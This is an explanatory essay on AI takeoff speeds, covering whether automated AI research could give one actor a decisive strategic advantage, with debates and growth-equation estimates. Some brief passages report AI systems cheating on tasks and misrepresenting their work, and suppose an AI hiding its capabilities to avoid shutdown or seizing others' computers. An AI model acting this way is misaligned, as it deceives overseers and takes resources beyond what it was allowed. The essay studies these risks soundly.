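# Months or years: how quickly self-improving AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage

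## What "months" and "years" refer to, and who expects which

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, though people may still do part of the work. For decades, a few mathematicians and computer scientists discussed it as a remote possibility. AI companies now use their own systems for a large share of the research behind the next ones, and the leading companies aim to automate that research. If the loop speeds up enough, years of AI progress could fit into months or less, which would be an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider this possible, based on preliminary evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and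 Microsoft.

The discussion mainly concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A developer can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

One worry about an intelligence explosion is that AI systems might escape human control. Another is that a developer, a state or an AI system might become too powerful for anyone to challenge. The usual term for this is a "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The holder of such an advantage has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

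That is a high bar. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the United States of 1945 as an example, since it had a few atom bombs and no nuclear rival. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it could hardly have taken the same route. An AI system could also do terrible harm without such an advantage, for instance by bringing down both civilisation and itself.

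Others expect the same loop to compound over years, because compute, experiments and industry hold it back. Rivals and governments would then have time to notice and respond. Both sides use the words "fast", "slow", "months" and "years", but often to refer to different periods.

### Three stretches of time

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. Its length depends a good deal on when you start measuring. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) put Yudkowsky's estimate at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from". It helps to divide the path from today's AI to a decisive strategic advantage into three parts.

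The first stage is the move from partial automation of AI research to full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all AI research and development without human labour. Partial automation is already here. Chan and colleagues describe research staff who delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, but also AI systems that cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and need people to step in. The length of this stage depends on which tasks AI systems learn last and how much those tasks delay the rest of the research until then.

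The next stage after full automation is the climb to systems vastly better than people at nearly everything. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold over "months or years", so the people who take the explosion most seriously don't choose between the two for this stage. Its length depends heavily on the returns to research effort, which determine whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

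The step from vastly superhuman systems to a decisive strategic advantage differs from the earlier steps because it depends on the world outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, since experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. But they also think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, where an attacker has little to manufacture.

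These stretches need not be similar in length. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a model by Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Davidson's percentages cover the whole economy and not just AI research, so they fit the division above only loosely. Alexander compares the result to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Someone who accepts Davidson's figures but thinks world domination would take another ten years of building, bargaining and fighting could honestly answer either "months" or "years" when asked how long takeoff takes.

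### Whether one project can outrun the world

The founding argument, in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), gives no timetable. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it leaves out the years in which weaker systems do some of the research and people do the rest.

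Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length in late 2008 about those years and who would control what came out of them. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is a sound effect for AI that improves itself extremely fast.) Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

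Hanson, the sceptic in this debate, expected growth hundreds of times faster than today's, but doubted that one project could keep it to itself. He counted perhaps four major changes of pace in the history of life and economies, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their statistics, he expected the next change to take a few years at most and to leave an economy that doubles every week to every month. He put the probability that the pattern would not continue in this way at a quarter to a half.

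Hanson made the point with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company secretly uses each generation of tools to build the next, and starts competing openly once it can dominate most industries. Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite this head start, its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' inputs also keep competitors close together.

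Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of such factors and added how quickly a competitor's output turns into its own input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's laboratory did not. People improve their tools, science and institutions, but the brains doing the improving stay the same, whereas an AI that can redesign itself has no such fixed part.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, put the difference into two small equations. Let *y* be what an investment has produced after time *t*, and *m* a constant rate of return. A fixed investment pays the same amount every year:

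*y* = *mt*

If the owner reinvests the returns, they grow with what is already there:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = e^(*mt*)

An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is like an investor who reinvests returns, but its gains compound at several levels because each improvement also changes how well it makes the next. Yudkowsky concluded that this process should either peter out, when improvements stop yielding further improvements, or accelerate sharply, which he called going "FOOM". He thought a gentle takeoff unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also saw no reason for AI to improve at a speed within the narrow range that people can follow, which he called a "keyhole".

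One commenter pointed out that *m* can take any value, so the equation by itself does not distinguish fast from slow. Another objected that an AI improves on a human timescale at first, possibly for many years, because people do all the work of improving it until it is very intelligent. Yudkowsky did not believe that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers, and he made only the qualitative claim.

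The distinction between speed and secrecy is clearer in one short exchange from the debate than in the long posts. Hanson remarked that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult "but hardly unheard-of". So a takeover by a single project does not have to happen overnight, but the project needs a head start that lasts long enough without interruption.

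### How fast a slow takeoff is

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's instalment on that chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Behind the categories stands a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system gets smarter is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When AI systems supply the effort, optimization power grows with their ability. The pace then depends on whether recalcitrance grows too, and how steeply.

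On Bostrom's scale, "months" and "years" both fall in the middle category, moderate takeoff, so two people who expect a moderate takeoff can still disagree sharply about which it will be.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead measures takeoff by economic growth in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), regardless of how intelligent any AI system is. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

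World output now doubles about every 25 years, by Alexander's figure, which is just under 3% growth a year. In a "slow takeoff", it would double in four years, which is about 19% a year. The term does not describe a world where human-level robots work for decades before much happens.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested the four-to-one ratio against estimates of world output back to prehistory, looking for any doubling within n years that had no earlier doubling within 4n years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no earlier doubling on record within 24,000 years. The figures for those times are sparse, particularly for the older case. No doubling since 3000 BC qualifies,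 even during the Industrial Revolution. A takeoff too fast for Christiano's definition would therefore be the first such case in about five thousand years, and a takeoff that satisfied it could still be the fastest economic change in history by a wide margin.

A comment by Christiano on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies in a simple case. Suppose AI can substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output. With a little human growth added, the total more than doubled in those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.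 If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people do. Leaving human growth aside, the total rose by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The boundary in this case is therefore at roughly a threefold yearly increase in AI output.

Christiano, the leading gradualist, was never certain that takeoff would be slow. When he wrote the essay, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%, and in the same comment he raised that to 40–50%.

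Yudkowsky objects to using world output as the measure. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and they can likewise delay many other uses of AI that would show up in output. They have no comparable power to block what an AI system does without permission. A system trying to avoid shutdown might also hide how capable it is. World output could therefore look ordinary until very late, even if AI abilities had grown smoothly.

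### Decades of diffusion

Both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect AI to overturn the economy within years of reaching some threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect the transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from the adoption of those products by firms, hospitals and governments. A laboratory can improve a method in weeks, but a hospital that wants to rely on the result has to test it, train its staff, sort out who is liable for errors and change its procedures. Similarly, factory owners had electric motors long before they saw the full benefit, because they first had to redesign their factories around the motors.

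Most of this concerns what happens after a capability exists. Someone could accept the argument about hospitals and factories and still expect AI research to be automated quickly, because it is digital and concentrated in a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of the step from intelligence to power. They see power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, as the main concern, and they think people and institutions can keep a good deal of control over who or what acquires it. Their "decades" and a company's "months" need not conflict unless someone claims that a decisive strategic advantage requires no diffusion.

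### The sudden view and the gradual view at full strength

A proponent of the sudden view can grant that technology has advanced along smooth curves so far. Those curves come from human minds, which think at a constant speed, and an intelligence explosion would add much faster ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind running a million times faster than ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If such minds could double the number of transistors on a chip in less than the year and a half human engineers needed, the old curve could not be extrapolated past their arrival, however many decades of data support it.

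Ability may also jump at certain thresholds. As Alexander retells the argument, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. An observer could not have foreseen this from studying chimpanzees. The second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution, equivalent to about one year in the history of AI since the 1950s.

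An AI system that is improving itself slowly might also gain hardware suddenly, by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or earning enough to rent thousands of times more than it had. Each later improvement would then run on all of it. Yudkowsky contrasted the five million years in which hominid brains grew fivefold with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. If anything like this happened inside one project, the others would still be working with the previous kind of AI when it finished, so being only a few months behind would not help them.

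Christiano, who expects gradual change, argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. People will use the mediocre systems, so progress will already be faster when the great one arrives, and rivals will have slightly worse versions of it. He considers human evolution a poor guide because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness and have enormous budgets, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will probably have made it already. Yudkowsky replies that humans gained general intelligence as a by-product of chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. He grants that its growth should look somewhat different when developers aim for it, but he does not think it follows that an almost-human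 AI with a tenth of the practical impact will probably come first.

Gradualists can also point to the size of the rest of the world. In Grace's reading group, Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant suggested that an AI might steal resources it could not earn. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate the assets of such a dominant firm.

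The two camps hold similar views on what a very rapid jump in ability would mean. In the same reading-group discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that there are several reasons to expect such a jump to produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world did not see it coming. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. However, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Impacts study of doublings, has argued that a slow takeoff could also produce a decisive strategic advantage.

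## How to calculate whether automated AI research accelerates

Bostrom's formula doesn't specify how steeply recalcitrance rises as a system improves. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this, and most recent calculations about a software intelligence explosion apply it to AI research. The equation compares the growth of the AI workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

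*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the compute that an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next halving takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows because each round needs three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so it takes 50% longer.

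If the work instead grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the rounds take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month. Each round is three-quarters as long as the one before, and if this pattern continued without interruption, infinitely many rounds would fit into eight months. The boundary between the two cases is where the work exactly doubles each time.

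### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues use this version for AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is software quality, meaning how much a developer's algorithms, data and code get out of a given amount of compute. When *A* doubles, the developer can, for example, train an equally capable system with half the compute. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how fast *A* rises. *E* is effective research labour, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents.

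The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps at any one moment. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

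(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

If the number of researchers is fixed and *β* is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. A field with a positive *β* needs more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

Under full automation, AI systems supply the research labour, so *E* depends on *A*. The usual assumption is that the two are proportional, *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. If *A* measures how cheaply an AI system runs, this is simple arithmetic, since a system that needs half the compute can run in twice as many copies. If *A* measures how cheaply a developer can train a system, better software produces smarter systems instead of more of them. Proportionality then requires that a doubling of training efficiency makes the workforce worth twice as many researchers, which Chan and colleagues call a "potentially questionable" assumption. Putting *kA* in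 place of *E* gives

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

where *c* is another constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If *λ* is smaller, the growth rate falls. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio *λ*/*β*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Roughly speaking, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles once.

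### Seventeen months on one curve

Chan and colleagues work through an example with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, the averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research. This makes *r* about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software currently takes to halve the compute needed for training. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about half a month. Adding up all nine gives

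4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Nine doublings would take 40.5 months at today's pace, so the 17 months contain about 40 months of ordinary progress. That progress looks gradual for over a year and then sudden, with just under 17 months' worth in the first twelve months and almost 24 in the next five. Under the equation, infinitely many more doublings would then follow in less than two months.

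If *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 1.0, however, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Progress never stops, but nine doublings take more than six years, and the pace at the end is under 30% of today's. The table shows how many months it takes for software quality to double a given number of times, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case.

| Doublings | *r* = 1.39 (*λ* 1.40, *β* 1.01) | *r* = 1 (constant pace) | *r* = 0.8 (*λ* 0.8, *β* 1.0) |
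|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 30.3 |
| 7 | 16.0 | 31.5 | 49.6 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 40.5 | 75.1 |

After one year, software quality would be about 13 times its starting value on the accelerating curve, 6 times on the constant one and 5 times on the fading one. Telling these curves apart would take better measurements than anyone outside the companies has now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve today, and those that cover the whole development process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year.

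The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponents. Chan and colleagues start their curve at today's pace, although an automated workforce equivalent to millions of researchers would presumably work faster than today's staff from the start. Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With the exponents from the 17-month example, nine doublings would then take less than four months.

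A fast start can also fit several years of progress into one when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate an extreme case in which *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Progress slows from the first week on, but the first year contains 30 doublings, which they count as about five years of progress at today's pace. The second year contains about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one. The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up after full automation, but the initial jump alone could put a developer years ahead of its rivals.

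Conversely, an *r* above 1 can mean very slow acceleration, because the speed depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, not their ratio. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a *λ* of 0.4 and a *β* of 0.32 for software. Its *r* is 1.25, not far below the 1.39 in the example, but the difference is only 0.08, so each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress would take more than six years to increase tenfold. Software would have to become about three trillion times better by then, which may well be impossible.

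Growth can look steady for years even if *r* is not exactly 1. With *GATE*'s exponents, the first year would contain 2.8 doublings, compared with 2.7 at a constant pace. Yudkowsky argues that a gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He is right about this equation over an unlimited future, since only an *r* of exactly 1 keeps growth steady indefinitely. Eth and Davidson add that people might hold progress near the boundary by slowing it when it seems too fast and easing the limits when it seems too slow. Intermittent lockdowns similarly kept the reproduction number of COVID-19 close to 1 for long periods in many countries.

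Progress would not follow the accelerating curve all the way to infinity. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord on how the time between rounds of research changes the dynamics. And *r* must fall below 1 at some point, because a fixed stock of chips can only do so much, however good the software.

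Whether *r* could stay high through nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, depends partly on how much room software has to improve. Eth and Davidson think it has a lot. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. Software that merely matched a person's learning efficiency would therefore be about a hundred times more efficient than the software in those runs, and Eth and Davidson expect the gap to be much larger by the time of full automation. This shows that a better way of learning exists, though AI researchers might find it very hard to discover.

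### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so all estimates of *r* come from research by people. The simplest estimate is the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the United States economy as an example. From 1948 to 2014, its productivity grew by 1.41% a year and its research input by 5.15%, so *r* was about 0.27. If software were like the rest of the economy, progress after full automation would fade quickly.

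Erdil and colleagues' best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They measured output by converting the engine's gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the amount of computing saved, and input by counting daily test runs on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the two rates gives an *r* of 2.4. However, this method works only if both series have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. Fitting the growth equation to the whole series gave an *r* of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could still be 1 or slightly more. Test runs are also closer to experimental compute than to labour, so the Stockfish data don't quite measure the input that full automation would multiply.

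They had much less data for four other kinds of software. They used the number of people who published papers in each field as the input and a single average rate of improvement as the output.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
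| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Logic solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a higher *r*, because *r* measures progress relative to the growth of the field rather than per year. All four medians are above 1, but three of the intervals include values below 1. Because there is only one observation per field, the results also depend heavily on the analysts' prior assumptions, and Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

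Eth and Davidson start from these figures and give the most weight to computer vision, since it's the closest to modern AI. They add a rough estimate for algorithms in general, whose efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. This gives an *r* of about 4. They then adjust upwards for improvements missing from the data and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. Each adjustment could double *r*, and the adjustments are based more on informal reasoning than on measurement.

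The estimates behind the 17-month curve come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1, the threshold for acceleration. The interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1. This is the best single piece of evidence for acceleration, because language models matter most here, but the lower end of the interval is only just above the threshold and the result depends on the method being sound.

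Several publications that find *r* above 1 therefore provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Ho was also an author of the 2024 study, and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's work rely heavily on the 2024 estimates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the same estimates and considers runaway growth in software plausible and worth preparing for, but finds the evidence inconclusive.

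Cunningham and colleagues reach a lower figure by counting compute as a research input alongside labour. As part of testing whether current models already sustain an acceleration, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, *r* would be about 2.1.

The two exponents, *λ* and *β*, are even harder to estimate than their ratio, *r*. When input and output both grow exponentially, we can estimate *r* from the data but learn almost nothing about *λ* and *β* separately. In the American productivity data, the two series move together so closely that 67 years of figures provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a *λ* of zero for these data, which would mean that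 the measured research input had no effect on productivity. They could rule out zero for Stockfish. For computer vision, their 90% interval for *λ* runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

This uncertainty affects the 17-month figure because the speed depends on the difference between the exponents. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but it would only make progress twice as fast even if researchers never duplicated work or waited for each other. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio *r* is more reliable than either exponent. If *r* stays at 1.39 but *λ* is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. With a *λ* of 0.5, it takes more than three and a half years.

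### Why *r* could be higher or lower

Some of the errors in these estimates probably make *r* look too low. Most of the estimates measure only how efficiently developers train a model and leave out later improvements, such as further training for particular skills or software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson think these improvements alone could double *r*. Counting AI researchers without considering their ability might also undervalue better ones. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, a smarter generation of AI would add more to research than *E* = *kA* implies.

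Other errors could make the estimate of *r* too high or too low. A count of papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the shortcuts between layers in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. If the number of researchers in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the number in the count, total input grew more slowly than the estimate assumes and the true *r* is higher, while faster growth would make it lower. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including universities would raise *r*, because universities' staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

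It is also unclear whether returns measured on training efficiency hold for the efficiency of running AI models, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the two improved at nearly the same rate in image recognition, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. This is some reassurance, but the finding comes from a much earlier generation of AI.

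The equation may not hold when research effort grows very fast. Economists tested it on inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, far more slowly than an automated workforce might. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible even for infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, because someone still has to run the experiments and wait for the results.

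The most serious problem is that computing power grew alongside research labour throughout the period the estimates cover. More compute let researchers run more and larger experiments, and it made some of their ideas useful. The transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. An estimate that compares progress only with the number of researchers attributes all of the resulting progress to them. In a software intelligence explosion only the workforce would grow, so the historical *r* is likely to be too high there.

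Ho and Whitfill show how large the correction could be by repeating their calculations with OpenAI's staff and compute instead of published papers. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. They assumed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. (The budget alone gives 59%. Counting only research staff and including their shares in the company raises it to about 75%, and they used the midpoint.) With these weights, *r* is about 0.96 when labour and compute grow together.

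If compute then stops growing, research effort grows only through labour's one-third share. Doubling the workforce multiplies total research effort by the cube root of two, a 26% increase, and *r* falls to a third of its former value. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07. On the worked curve, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last. From the same starting pace, the nine doublings that took 17 months would take more than 23 years.

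That correction assumes the two-thirds share stays the same however abundant researchers become. An automated workforce might design better experiments or turn to ideas that need little compute, which would weaken the limit. Or it might run out of useful work without more chips, which would tighten the limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute at four AI companies, but their two versions of the model gave opposite answers. Ho and Whitfill would prefer an experiment that gives researchers compute budgets of random size and compares how many improvements each budget yields.

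## What could hold the acceleration back

### Experiments need chips

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers because they measured computing power in two ways. Both times they estimated the elasticity of substitution, written *σ* (sigma), which describes how easily labour can replace compute in research. If *σ* is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the amount of compute limits research effort, however many researchers are added.

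Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and automation then expands the workforce a hundredfold on the same chips. With a *σ* of 2, research effort grows about thirtyfold. With a *σ* of 0.5, it less than doubles, however many researchers are added. With a *σ* below 1, an intelligence explosion would be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant human staff could then also produce an explosion. A *σ* below 1 would therefore prevent a software intelligence explosion, although the first wave of automated researchers might still bring a one-off gain.

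Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they looked at how much the companies' ratio of compute to staff changed in response. *σ* is above 1 if a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of compute raises that ratio by more than 10%.

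For raw compute, they found a *σ* of 2.58. As prices fell, the companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, which makes sense if compute can replace labour. For the other estimate, they counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. These runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labour. This gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

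Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be "badly wrong". But Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI's final training runs used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. The estimate for raw compute depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently as a check, *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

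It is still unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. If a run a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments, but compute still limits the total. To get around that limit, automated researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs.

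One automated research system is already limited more by chips than by labour. *SplatLab* (2026) describes AI agents that work on 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique for turning photographs into three-dimensional scenes. The agents reproduce a published method, change it, train the new version and write a paper. They finish in days a cycle that takes a graduate student months, and the rate of discovery then depends on how much training the chips can do. Experiments at a leading AI company are far larger, so chips would presumably become the limit sooner there.

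Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheap ways to get better evidence. Companies could run Ho and Whitfill's random-budget experiment on AI labour instead of their own staff. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Small experiments might also miss the most valuable ideas. By one influential estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of these gains by removing modern components from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network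 that language models used before the transformer. Published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76.

In experiments with LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data produced another gain that grows with scale. Combined with smaller improvements, these two changes bring the total gain in compute efficiency to about 3,360-fold, and they account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

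The measured progress may therefore come largely from one idea, the transformer, whose benefits grew as companies trained larger models, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas. If companies had stopped adding compute, most of that progress might have stopped too. On this slower estimate, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, which puts *r* just under 0.7 if research inputs triple each year.

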